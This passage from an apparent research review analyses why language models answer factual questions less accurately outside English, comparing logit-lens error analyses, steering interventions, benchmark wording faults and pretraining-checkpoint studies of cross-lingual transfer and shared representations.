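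For 171 of the wrong answers, the right English answer appears inside the model. These are the late errors, the ones that could be rendering failures. The other 616, nearly four-fifths of the total, are early errors. They include failures of subject resolution, failures of retrieval and facts the model never learned, which the lens cannot separate.

The share of late errors varies widely between languages. The next table is based on the test questions, about 250 per language, again scaled to 1,000.

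| Language of the question | Wrong answers | Late errors | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 976 | 179 | 18% |
| Japanese | 936 | 77 | 8% |
| Korean | 895 | 113 | 13% |
| French | 536 | 148 | 28% |
| Spanish | 638 | 228 | 36% |
| English | 387 | 105 | 27% |

The English row is a control, because the model has nothing to translate when the question is in English. It still loses the right answer after layer 21 in 27% of its English errors. Some of the late errors in other languages probably have the same cause, so the share of late errors overstates how many come from changing language.

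In another respect, counting errors understates the role of the last layers. If the English answer never appears, the model cannot fail to convert it, so a language with many early errors has few chances to make late ones. An alternative is to treat success as a product of two rates:

$$P(\text{right via English}) = P(\text{English answer appears}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{English answer appears}).$$

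On the test questions, the product of the two rates is 0.56 × 0.81 = 0.46 for English and 0.29 × 0.49 = 0.14 for the other languages together, a gap of 31 points before rounding. Matching English on the first rate alone would gain the other languages 13 points, matching it on the second alone would gain them 9, and the remaining 9 require matching both. By this calculation, conversion accounts for a substantial part of the gap, even though most errors occur early. The calculation relies on the same lens readings as the error counts, so it is no more reliable than they are.

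### Why the conversion rate is 39.56%

The conversion rate is the share of questions answered correctly among those where the English answer appeared. Lu and colleagues report 39.56%, which seems inconsistent with their own split of 213 right answers and 171 late errors per 1,000 prompts. Those counts give a rate of 213/384, or about 55%.

That calculation assumes that every right answer passed through a visible English answer, but 52 of the 213 did not, so the rate over the whole question set is 161/332, or 48%. The reported 39.56% is consistent with this. It is lower because it averages the five languages' rates on the test questions, so each language counts equally, including Chinese at 0%.

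### Counting only facts known in English

Wang and colleagues examined only errors on questions that the model answered correctly in English. This is a sensible way to study divergence, but it excludes many early errors and so raises the share of late ones.

The figures from Llama-3.2-3B show how large this effect could be. The model answered 61% of the test questions correctly in English. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 387 of every 1,000 non-English prompts test a fact it misses in English. Suppose it also misses all of these in the other language, which is close to what Liu and colleagues saw in OLMo. The other 400 errors are then on facts the model knows in English. If all 171 late errors are among those 400, they make up 43% of them, compared with 22% of all errors.

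This is a ceiling, because some late errors may involve facts that the model also misses in English. Reading the states at layers 22 to 25 raises the ceiling only to between 46% and 48%. At layer 26, where the lens shows the right English answer in half of all errors, the calculation no longer sets a useful limit. Selecting facts by English accuracy can double the late share without making late errors the majority, unless layer 26 is the right layer to read.

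Wang and colleagues plotted eleven examples and averaged the rank curves over all wrong answers, but they didn't count how many errors were late. The average doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, so their evidence is compatible with a late share of 22% or of 80%.

### What the shortcut implies

The linear shortcut that replaces the last layers gives a separate estimate. It removed 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's.

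These percentages are best read as a lower limit on late failures. One linear function is a crude substitute for several layers, so a better repair might recover more answers. The percentages are also net figures, with the answers the shortcut spoiled subtracted from those it fixed. However, tuning the shortcut on the test questions probably inflates the percentages a little.

This estimate also counts errors on facts that the model misses in English. Outside English, LLaMA2 gets about 294 of every 1,000 questions wrong, and the shortcut removes 47 of these errors. If every fact LLaMA2 misses in English is also missed in the other languages, only about 108 of the 294 errors concern facts it knows in English. The shortcut would then remove up to 43% of these errors, which are the ones Wang and colleagues set out to explain. The match with the ceiling for Llama-3.2-3B is a coincidence, but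 both studies are compatible with the late stage causing roughly a fifth of all errors and up to two-fifths of errors on facts known in English.

However, the shortcut removed a larger share of errors in English than in the other languages: 20% against 16% in LLaMA2, and 21% against 14% in BLOOM. This fits the late errors that Llama-3.2-3B makes in English.

### Models, prompts and scoring

The two studies also differ in almost every other choice.

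| | Wang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA2-7B, BLOOM-560M | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Languages besides English | 11 and 6, mostly in Latin script | 5, of which 3 are East Asian |
| Facts | 2,619, nearly a quarter of them official languages | 477 in ten relations of similar size |
| Prompt | A question, then "The answer is:" | Usually an unfinished sentence |
| Answer scored | Complete answer | Next token |
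| Errors examined | Those on facts known in English | All |
| Evidence for the stage | Average rank curves and examples | Top-ranked token at layer 21 |
| Average accuracy | 71% and 43%, including English | 21%, excluding English |

The choice of languages alone would change the share of errors attributed to the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, that share is highest in Spanish and French, and seven of the eleven other languages studied in LLaMA2 are European. Even in the same model, a study of Japanese, Korean and Chinese would attribute a smaller share to the last layers than a study of Spanish, Catalan and French.

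The prompt may matter more. LLaMA2 answered 54% of its Chinese questions correctly and Llama-3.2-3B only 2%, a gap that is hard to explain by the models alone. An unfinished sentence can continue in many ways, whereas "The answer is:" signals that a short answer should follow. With the recall vector, which seems to supply a similar signal, early errors on the non-English test questions fell from 651 to 405 per 1,000, while late errors rose from 148 to 201. The late share of these errors therefore rose from 19% to 33% with the same model and questions.

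Late errors rose because the model can fail at more than one stage on the same question. When the vector helps the model find an answer it used to miss, the last layers may still lose that answer, so the error counts as late instead of early. A study therefore assigns each question to the first stage where it detects a failure and does not count any later ones.

A multiple-choice test can miss the last stage, rendering, altogether, because the model has to choose the right answer but not produce its name. Von Rad and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen-2.5 7B for consistency. One of them, DCO, trains a model to spread its probability over the possible answers in the same way in every language. It raised the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly in all 12 languages by 6.5 points, from 5.3%. But when the model had to write its own answers to KLAR questions, accuracy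 in the training languages fell by 0.6 points. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that DCO mainly shifts probability between answers the model can already reach.

*Fair Fact-Checking* divides the gap differently, using a task in which the model doesn't have to answer with names. Eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters judged whether each of 1,500 claims was true, in English and seven other languages. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. On average, the score was 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages.

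To divide this gap, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true claims from false ones using the model's hidden states. The probe did worse outside English, and this shortfall in what the states encode accounts for 0.026 of the gap. The other 0.021 arises because the model's output uses less of what the probe can find (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Llama-3B's Arabic verdicts scored 0.523, close to chance, while the probe scored 0.871 on the same states.

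The roughly even division is closer to the product calculation for Llama-3.2-3B than to the error counts, but the tasks are very different. The verdict is a single token, so the failure to use encoded information can't be a failure to translate an answer. A probe can also learn to use information that the model never relies on, which would inflate the 0.021.

### Both vectors together

If early and late errors were separate groups, repairing each should fix different questions, and the gains should add up. Lu and colleagues applied the recall vector at layer 3 and the translation vector at layer 25 in the same run. They report an average gain of 19.04 points, and 37.6 points in the lowest-performing language. The detailed results in their appendix show slightly larger gains.

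| Language of the question | Original accuracy | With both vectors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 41.8% | 39.4 |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 33.9% | 27.4 |
| Korean | 10.5% | 29.0% | 18.6 |
| French | 46.4% | 48.4% | 2.0 |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 52.8% | 16.6 |
| English | 61.3% | 63.7% | 2.4 |

The five non-English gains average 20.8 points. The headline figures may come from a different data split, since the comparison with other methods uses three random splits.

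Over all non-English test questions, the translation vector alone gained 11.4 points and the recall vector alone gained 19.3. Using both gained 21 points. If they had fixed different questions, the gain would have been nearly 31, so they must largely fix the same ones. This weakens the case for treating the translation vector's gain as a measure of rendering errors.

Even with both vectors, the model gets 588 of every 1,000 non-English test questions wrong. In about 212 of these, the right English answer ranks first in the middle layers, up from 148 before any intervention. The other 376 are the hardest to interpret, because the model may not have the fact, it may have failed to identify the subject, or the two vectors may be too general to recover the fact.

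### The layers at which correction works

If correction worked only in the last layers, most errors would probably arise there. More recent studies don't support this, though they address other tasks.

*Fair Fact-Checking* shifts and rotates each language's hidden states to line up with the English ones. The researchers tried layers between 15% and 97% of the way through each model and recorded the best single layer for each of the 56 combinations of model and language. Only two of these best layers were in the lowest 30% of the model. In those low layers, a probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.76 outside English, compared with about 0.90 in higher layers. The correction apparently works only if the hidden states already contain information about whether a claim is true.

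*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B on mathematics problems, using English as the reference. Steering at each of five layers (4, 12, 20, 34 and 38) improved on the unmodified model, and layer 20 worked best overall.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* covers factual questions, but it tests preferences rather than errors. The steering was meant to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions with the answers it favours in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. A sweep over all 48 layers found no common best layer. For German, the best layer was 24, 40 or 45, depending on how the researchers paired the English and German answers used to build the steering vector. One of the three pairing schemes had only about eight usable test subjects per language, so some of this variation may be noise.

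| Study | Correction | Layers tried | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Recall vector | 0–5 of 28 | 3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Translation vector | 21–27 of 28 | 21 |
| Wang and colleagues | Shortcut, LLaMA2 | 20–32 of 32 | 30 |
| Wang and colleagues | Shortcut, BLOOM | 12–24 of 24 | 21 |
| *Fair Fact-Checking* | Shift and rotation | 15–97% of depth | Nearly all above 30% |
| *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning* | Steering | 4, 12, 20, 34, 38 | 20 |
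| *Inference-Time Steering* | Steering | All 48 | 24–47 |

Lu and colleagues never tried the recall vector in the middle of the model or the translation vector in its first half, and Wang and colleagues started no shortcut before the halfway point. Each team therefore found the best layer within the stage it already suspected, so the best layers are weak evidence about where errors arise. In the other studies, corrections work across a wide range of layers, which suggests that a correction at one layer can make up for a fault at another.

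### Errors in the questions

Some errors begin before the forward pass, because the question is badly worded. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) examined this in MLAMA, an older benchmark from which KLAR's facts indirectly derive. MLAMA's creators translated sentence templates and names separately, then combined them without adjusting the grammar. In Russian, for example, the sentence about the birthplace of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya uses the masculine form of "was born". The Czech template for capital cities uses the word for financial capital.

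Semenov and Sennrich tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on the original sentences and on versions that Google Translate had produced from complete English sentences. For each fact, the model ranked the right object against up to 50 wrong ones, and the researchers measured how often the right one came first.

| Language | Templates | Whole-sentence translation | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
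| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 15% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 22% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 7% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | None |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | None |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | 17% |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | 43% |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | 53% |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | 4% |

In Russian, better wording removed about the same share of LLaMA2's errors as the shortcut did on KLAR (17%). For the Czech question that asks for a country's capital, the rate rose from 52% to 89%.

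Grammar accounts for only part of the improvement, because Google Translate sometimes adds helpful details, such as that *The Pianist* is a film. In a more controlled test for the four Slavic languages, the researchers had GPT-4o mini translate each sentence with fixed names. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points in Russian, 3.6 in Czech and 0.4 in Ukrainian, and fell by 5.4 in Croatian. So the effect of grammar alone is probably smaller than the table suggests, and it varies between languages.

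Benchmarks that accept only the dictionary form of a name, such as MLAMA, mark some correct answers as wrong. In a sentence such as "She was born in Stockholm", Russian and Czech change the ending of the city's name. For relations that require such endings, the model ranked the inflected name on average 6 to 9 places above the dictionary form.

A lens study would probably assign these two faults to different stages. A question about financial capital gives the model no reason to retrieve a city, so the right English answer would be missing and the error would count as early. If the scoring rejected a correct but inflected answer, the error would count as late, because the English name could rank first in the middle layers before the model produced the inflected word.

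KLAR avoids part of the problem, since an answer after "The answer is:" can stand in its dictionary form. But its templates still insert subjects' names without adjusting them. *Inference-Time Steering* checked KLAR by hand, found translation errors and some wrong reference answers, and rebuilt the part it needed. The prompts that Lu and colleagues print also have faults. Their French question about Brazil's currency uses the country's Spanish name, and their Spanish question uses the French name. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues repeated their error analysis with corrected questions, so it is unclear how many of the early and late errors in either study come from the wording.

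## When during pretraining do answers become consistent across languages?

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models. If a finished model answers badly in Arabic, its answers don't show whether its Arabic was still improving when training ended or had stopped improving long before. To find out, researchers ask the same questions of a series of checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training.

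Liu and colleagues tested checkpoints from across pretraining in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, a separate paper from their work on entity alignment. They chose OLMo-1.7 7B because its developers, unlike most, had released both the checkpoints and the training text, a mostly English corpus called Dolma. They tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, when the model had been trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

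At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,197 KLAR questions from 12 relations, in 12 languages and seven scripts. Each question followed three randomly chosen solved examples. The model could write up to ten tokens, and an answer counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in them. This limit may cut off long names in Greek or Arabic script, which usually take more tokens.

### How accuracy and consistency grow

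English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000, after roughly 209 billion tokens, and barely improved over the remaining 350,000 steps. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much sooner, typically before step 2,000, when the model had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, or half a percent of the full training run. Greek also stopped improving early. French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, which all use the Latin script, kept improving.

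Accuracy was low at the early plateaus. At step 400,000, the model was right on 82% of facts in English, 60% in French, 53% in Spanish and 31% in Russian, but only 17% to 20% in Greek, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. These percentages come from the paper's error counts, which leave out facts whose names are spelled the same in another of the 12 languages, so they understate accuracy in languages such as French.

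Turkish kept improving and Greek stopped, even though Greek, unlike Turkish, is in the same language family as English. Liu and colleagues conclude that a shared script matters more than a shared language family. The amount of training text could also explain part of the pattern, since Dolma contains far more French than Ukrainian, for example.

Each language's consistency with English rose and fell with the model's accuracy in that language, which capped consistency at roughly 0.2 for Arabic and 0.7 for French. Consistency between pairs of Latin-script languages rose throughout training. Consistency between Russian and Ukrainian rose more slowly and less steadily, and the average over all language pairs levelled off early.

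### How often a fact appears in the training text

Liu and colleagues suspected that the model mostly memorises facts that appear many times in its training data. To estimate how often a fact appears, they counted the Dolma documents that contain both its subject and its object. For example, to count the Chinese version of the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they searched for documents containing the Chinese words for both France and Paris.

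This count is rough. A document can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital. If two languages spell both names the same way, as English and French do here, they get the same count. A search for the dictionary form of a name also misses documents that use another form, which is probably common in Russian, Greek and Turkish, where names change their endings.

The count still tracked recall closely when the researchers pooled all the languages. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but reached 0.95 at step 30,000 and was 0.93 at step 400,000. Part of this correlation must come from differences between languages, since English facts are both frequent and well recalled, and most Arabic facts are neither. But the researchers found the same upward trend within individual languages.

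There is also experimental evidence that repetition itself improves recall, so the difference between frequent and rare facts is not only that frequent ones are easier. When Gaber and colleagues inserted invented facts into the training text, accuracy was near chance for facts the model had never seen and rose with the number of appearances, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The timing, however, suggests that memorising frequent facts doesn't explain the early plateaus. Arabic, Japanese and Korean had levelled off by step 2,000, when a fact's frequency was still only weakly related to whether the model answered correctly. The model may have got its first correct answers in these languages by learning the question format and guessing a common answer.

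### Predicting whether the model recalls a particular fact

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the count could predict recall of individual facts. For each language, they chose a threshold $t$ and predicted that the model would recall a fact if at least $t$ documents mentioned it. With $f_i$ as the count for fact $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the model recalled it and 0 if it did not, they chose the threshold that made the most predictions correct:

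$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathbf{1}(f_i \ge t) = y_i\,\right].$$

For Catalan, the best threshold was 2,506 documents. The paper gives a full breakdown for the 950 Catalan facts whose names are not spelled the same in another language.

| Catalan facts | Model recalled the fact | Model did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In at least 2,506 documents | 25 | 17 | 42 |
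| In fewer documents | 359 | 549 | 908 |
| Total | 384 | 566 | 950 |

The rule is correct for 25 + 549 = 574 of the 950 facts, or 60.4%. The model got 566 facts wrong, so predicting failure every time would be correct for 59.6%, and using the counts gives only eight more correct predictions.

The same comparison is possible for every language. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting a language's more common outcome, which is success for English, French and Spanish and failure for the others.

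| Language | Facts recalled | Threshold (documents) | Threshold rule correct | Same prediction for every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7% | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| French | 60.4% | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 53.3% | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Catalan | 40.4% | 2,506 | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Turkish | 37.5% | 3,068 | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 31.0% | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Chinese | 26.3% | 502 | 74.6% | 73.7% |
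| Ukrainian | 22.3% | 219 | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Korean | 20.0% | 402 | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Japanese | 18.4% | 352 | 81.8% | 81.6% |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Greek | 16.6% | 483 | 83.5% | 83.4% |

The frequency rule beats a constant prediction by more than two points only in Spanish. Liu and colleagues call frequency a strong predictor for many languages because the rule does much better than random guessing. It scores higher in Arabic than in French because the model is nearly always wrong in Arabic, which makes failure easy to predict. Only one Arabic fact reaches the threshold.

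This is consistent with the correlation of 0.93, which describes how the success rate changes with frequency across many facts. Suppose the model recalls 10% of the rarest facts in a language and 45% of the fairly common ones. Recall rises with frequency, but failure is still the better prediction for every one of those facts. Frequency therefore explains well why some groups of facts do better than others, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the model will recall a particular fact.

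### Rare facts that the model recalls anyway

In most languages other than English, the model's correct answers are mainly about facts below the threshold, including 209 of 210 in Arabic, 238 of 239 in Korean and 359 of 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute these answers mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually frequent. On their account, the model gets most of its knowledge by reading facts often, in any language, and carries some facts over from English.

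They offer several reasons for thinking that the rare facts come from English:

- **Type of fact.** The rare facts that the model recalls are concentrated in relations with few possible answers, mostly names, such as continents and religions. In Latin-script languages they cover more relations, including citizenship, where names often resemble the English ones. The Catalan for Bulgaria, for instance, is "Bulgària".
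- **Spelling.** Few of these facts have an answer spelled exactly as in English (3% in Catalan, 12% in French and none in the non-Latin scripts), so the model is not just repeating an English string.
- **Timing.** Accuracy on these facts rises quickly at the start of training. In Arabic, Greek and Korean it passes 60% within the first 20,000 steps.
- **Similarity to English.** The model's hidden states for these questions are more similar to its states for the English versions than they are for rare facts that it gets wrong.

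For the last comparison, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the final-token hidden states of each question and its English translation, averaged over all layers. They left out facts whose answer is spelled the same in both languages. The two groups of rare facts started at similar levels, but after about step 50,000 the recalled ones were clearly and consistently more similar to English. The exception was Ukrainian, where the groups differed little. Liu and colleagues suggest that Ukrainian benefits more from Russian than from English.

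### How strong is the case for transfer?

A fact counts as rare if it appears in fewer documents than its language's threshold, which is very high for some languages. A Catalan fact in 2,000 documents counts as rare, whereas a Spanish fact in six documents does not. The model may therefore have seen some "rare" Catalan facts often enough to learn them in Catalan. This is less of a concern in Arabic or Korean, where most facts appear in very few documents or none.

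Guessing could account for many of the remaining successes. Of the 1,197 questions, 337 are about continents or religions. A model choosing at random among six continents would get about 35 of the 212 continent questions right, and the solved examples before each question probably show it some of the options. Those 35 would be a sixth of the Arabic total, which is only 210 correct answers.

The curves also suggest that many Arabic answers are unstable. Since nearly all the Arabic answers that are right at the end belong to the rare group, accuracy on that group has to reach 100% at the last checkpoint. If it was still near 60% at step 20,000, when overall Arabic accuracy had already levelled off, then about 80 of the correct answers at that step must have been to questions outside the group, which the model later got wrong. The random choice of examples could explain some of this change if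 the examples differed between checkpoints.

If similarity to English caused the correct answers, the states should become more similar before or as the answers improve. But the model recalled over 60% of these facts in Arabic, Greek and Korean by step 20,000, and the two groups separated clearly in similarity only after about step 50,000. Averaging across layers could have hidden an earlier difference confined to a few of them.

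The difference may also result from answering correctly. The hidden state at the end of a question helps determine the answer, so two runs about to name the same city should have similar states. The two groups probably also contain different kinds of questions, since the recalled facts are concentrated in a few relations, and the researchers don't report comparing facts within the same relation. An average over all layers can't show which stage improved. The same increase could come from better subject resolution in the early layers, better retrieval in the middle ones, or both.

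Experiments that change the training text provide better evidence of transfer. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, a model trained on no Persian text about the tested subjects still answered some questions about them correctly in Persian. On facts that it got right in English, its accuracy in Persian was close to the baseline of an English-only model when the subject had fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, and 46% to 51% when the subject had between 100,000 and 10 million.

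Transfer from English therefore occurs and depends on how much English text the model was trained on, as Liu and colleagues propose. But it replaces only part of what the model would learn from Persian text. For subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, accuracy was 51% without Persian mentions and 82% with them.

The Persian experiment also shows that guessing can easily be mistaken for transfer. When the researchers replaced the similar wrong options with ones drawn at random from the same relation, accuracy on facts known in English rose from 39.9% to 49.9%. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, which are rare in English text, it rose from 25.0% to 55.2%. A Persian name suggests that the answer is an Iranian city, which rules out most random options. OLMo had to write its answers without options, but a name can still narrow down the likely answers to a question about a person's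 religion or native language.

Even a low rate of transfer could matter for a fact that almost never appears in Arabic. At the 5.9% transfer score that Gaber and colleagues measured in their larger English–Arabic model, 10,000 English documents would be worth about 600 Arabic ones. This is a rough illustration, because their facts appeared at most 1,000 times per language and half their training text was Arabic. Gaber and colleagues consider the OLMo study too confounded to isolate transfer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the conditions for each kind of learning would require controlled changes to the training text.

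### Do other studies of training agree?

Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) studied a later stage of training in *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*. They continued training a finished 13-billion-parameter English–Japanese model on biomedical papers in one language at a time. At each checkpoint, they asked it four-option multiple-choice questions built from the same collection of papers. Some questions closely followed the wording of the text, some rephrased it, and some were in the other language.

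| Questions | Accuracy after training on English | Accuracy after training on Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original wording | 36.1% → 59.6% | 45.7% → 75.9% |
| Rephrased in the same language | 32.6% → 54.7% | 34.9% → 53.8% |
| Asked in the other language | Up 3.6 points | Up 3.1 points |

The model thus steadily learned facts in the language it was reading, but very little of this carried over to the other language. While the model trained on English, its predictions of Japanese documents improved only during the first iterations, and mostly on English words, numbers and punctuation inside the Japanese text. The OLMo study also found that transfer is early, small and greatest where the languages share tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that training in one language also made the model forget some facts in the other, which offset part of the gain. Forgetting could also explain some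 of the instability in OLMo's Arabic answers.

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained very small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on thousands of invented facts about when and where people were born and died. This let them control all the training data. They stated the facts in two artificial languages that used different words but shared the names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages. The rest appeared in only one, so the researchers could test whether the models recalled them in the other.

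All the models learned to recall facts almost perfectly in the language they had read them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The models that transferred poorly diverged from the others early in training, when they began to group their hidden states by language more than by meaning. One model transferred birth and death years perfectly but not cities, so transfer also varied with the type of fact.

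Blum and colleagues then changed the training text to see what caused the split. In real text, Spanish documents mention Spanish cities more often than German ones do, so the language of a document is a clue to the answer. Adding facts that made every answer equally common in both languages improved transfer, even in models that had read no fact in both. Transfer was worst when the same facts were added in a way that made language a stronger clue. This suggests that consistency depends on what a model reads early on as well as how much. But both languages in the experiment use the same names, so the model never has to recognise a foreign name or translate an answer. The experiment therefore mainly tests retrieval, and its language pair is more like French and English than Arabic and English.

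None of these studies follows factual recall through the pretraining of a large multilingual model, so it is unclear whether OLMo's early plateaus occur in models trained on much more Arabic or Japanese. The available checkpoints also limit such a test. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), a study of shared concept spaces, reports that the first released checkpoint of Apertus, a model trained on 1,811 languages, comes after 210 billion tokens. OLMo had trained on about that many by step 50,000, when its English accuracy had nearly stopped improving and its Arabic accuracy had long been flat. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) found that word translation also changes early, as models mostly copy the input word before they learn to translate it. Checkpoints that start as late as those of Apertus could miss both changes.

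## Does the growth of shared representations make answers consistent?

If shared internal representations make a model's answers consistent across languages, sharing should grow before consistency or alongside it. The OLMo checkpoints fit this only in part. Liu and colleagues found that the hidden states for rare non-English facts kept moving closer to those for the English versions during pretraining, even for facts the model never learned to recall. They conclude that this alignment makes transfer between languages possible but does not guarantee a right answer.

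The unlearned facts were chosen because the model got them wrong at the last checkpoint, so accuracy on them had to end at zero however well the states aligned. Similarity to the English states didn't have to rise, though, so the result does show that a model's states can move towards English without the answer following.

Testing the order of events requires many checkpoints, and for years researchers had few. In 2024, Wang, Minervini and Ponti studied how alignment emerges in BLOOM, but its developers had released only four to eight checkpoints per model, depending on model size. Three studies from 2026 look more closely. Two use word translation, and the third changes how models split text into tokens.

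### Shared concepts in EuroLLM's checkpoints

*When Meanings Meet* applies Dumas and colleagues' patching method, which they used on finished models, to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained on 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, the researchers average the states for a word such as "mill" over many language pairs, often 42, and insert the averaged states from layer 10 onwards while the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into Russian. They check whether the model writes the Russian word for "mill" and compare its accuracy with its accuracy when it translates "mill" from Estonian without patching.

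The test succeeds only if the source languages share a representation of "mill" and the later layers can turn that representation into Russian. A failure at an early checkpoint doesn't show which of the two is missing.

For most language pairs, the inserted states worked about as well as the model's ordinary translations, or better, across the checkpoints. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of training, so the researchers conclude that shared concept spaces arise early. However, many outputs from the first two checkpoints were gibberish, and the ordinary translations were easy to match at that point.

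The researchers also inserted states from runs in which the model copied an English word. For English output, these states worked best at first, but for Russian and Chinese output they did no better than the averages from other languages, and sometimes worse. This is some evidence against a concept space that starts as English-only and later includes other languages, although the model could still convert every input into something close to English internally.

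The output language mattered more than the input language. Patching brought the largest gains for English, smaller ones for Chinese and the smallest for Russian, which matches their order by amount of training data. Since patching largely bypasses reading the input word, these differences probably come from the step between the concept and the output word, which in factual recall is rendering.

### How good the shared concepts are

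Native speakers sorted the patched outputs by type of error. Partly right answers, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", outnumbered completely wrong ones. The share of completely wrong answers stayed level or fell during training, so the representations already contained much of the meaning before the model could produce the exact word.

A near miss of this kind matters more in a factual question. If a Korean prompt leads to a state that represents Austria only as some central European country, the model may well retrieve a city of the right kind but not Vienna. Rare words had the least reliable representations. For the least frequent French and Spanish words, patching produced more wrong English translations than the model did without patching. If the same holds for names, alignment is weakest for the rare facts on which answers diverge most.

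For the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers used less web text, more high-quality text, and translated documents that paired many languages with one another instead of mostly with English. Exact translations then became more common while synonyms stayed level, and lower-resource languages such as Finnish and Estonian improved. The developers attribute the gains to the new translated documents, but the rest of the mixture changed at the same time. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that alignment emerges early in training and has no clear relationship with the amount of translated text, although translated text helped during the first 20,000 steps in one of its tests.

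Some of the apparent gains from patching came from resolving ambiguous words the way the test expected, not from better translation. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" where the test expected "attorney". Averaging over many languages removed the "avocado" meaning, because few of them use one word for both, and the patched model gave the expected answer. A curve of patching accuracy therefore partly measures which meaning the model chooses.

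The researchers repeated the experiment, with English output only, on Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B. Apertus passed the test at its first released checkpoint and barely improved afterwards. OLMo-2, an English-centred model whose first checkpoint comes after 1 billion tokens, improved gradually over training. Copied English words also gave it better states than the multilingual averages did, especially early in training. The researchers suggest that OLMo-2 aligns its languages later because its training data contains so little non-English text.

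If the older OLMo model behaves like OLMo-2, its shared concepts were still developing long after its accuracy in Arabic had levelled off. But English output doesn't test whether a model can write Arabic, which an Arabic answer also requires. OLMo-2 might learn to read Arabic words into a shared space without getting any better at writing them.

### From copying a word to translating it

*Copy First, Translate Later*, by some of the same researchers, covers the period of training that EuroLLM's checkpoints miss. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with English making up half of the text, and did not deliberately include translated text. They saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens, up to 37 billion.

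They tested 100 words in all 72 directions between the nine languages, which gives 7,200 word pairs. In 77.1% of the pairs, the word and its translation share no tokens, so the model can't get the answer by copying. The abilities appeared in this order:

| Tokens processed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | When asked to translate, it copied one of the example answers in 33.6% of cases, the highest rate in training |
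| 7.5 billion | Copying the word it was meant to translate became the more common error |
| 9.5 billion | When asked to repeat a word, it succeeded 94.1% of the time |
| About 11 billion | It first translated words that share no tokens with their translations |
| 37 billion | It translated 32.1% of all pairs correctly |

At the peak, copies made up more than half of the model's outputs. Some mistakes combined copying with translation. Asked to translate the German *irrtümlich* (mistaken) into French, the model wrote *irréparable*. It had copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as a real French word with a different meaning.

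Early copying of example answers may also explain some of OLMo's first correct answers in Arabic. OLMo's prompts included solved examples before each question, and its Arabic accuracy levelled off at about the same point in training. Nobody has checked this explanation, and the two models differ in their training data.

To find out when each part of the model develops, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints without further training. They divided the 24 layers into a bottom block (0–9), a middle block (10–15) and a top block (16–23), where the logit lens shows the model settling on the output language.

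| Blocks from the final model | Blocks from an earlier checkpoint | Translation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom and top | Middle | 90% of the final model's accuracy with a middle block from 18.8 billion tokens, 98% from 25 billion |
| Bottom and middle | Top | About the same as the row above in the first half of training, slightly lower after that |
| Middle | Bottom and top | No better than the unchanged checkpoint |

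The middle layers were therefore nearly finished halfway through training, well before this was visible in the model's own translations. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that shared mechanisms form before the behaviour that depends on them.

The second row concerns rendering, the step that puts a concept into the output language. The top layers kept pace with the middle ones for the first half of training and then lagged a little, so this model seems to learn rendering only slightly later than it learns the shared concepts. The bottom block seems to learn more slowly, because every combination that included its final version improved on the unchanged checkpoint. But those layers also control copying, so their final version may help by suppressing copies rather than by reading foreign words better, and factual questions are less likely to prompt copying.

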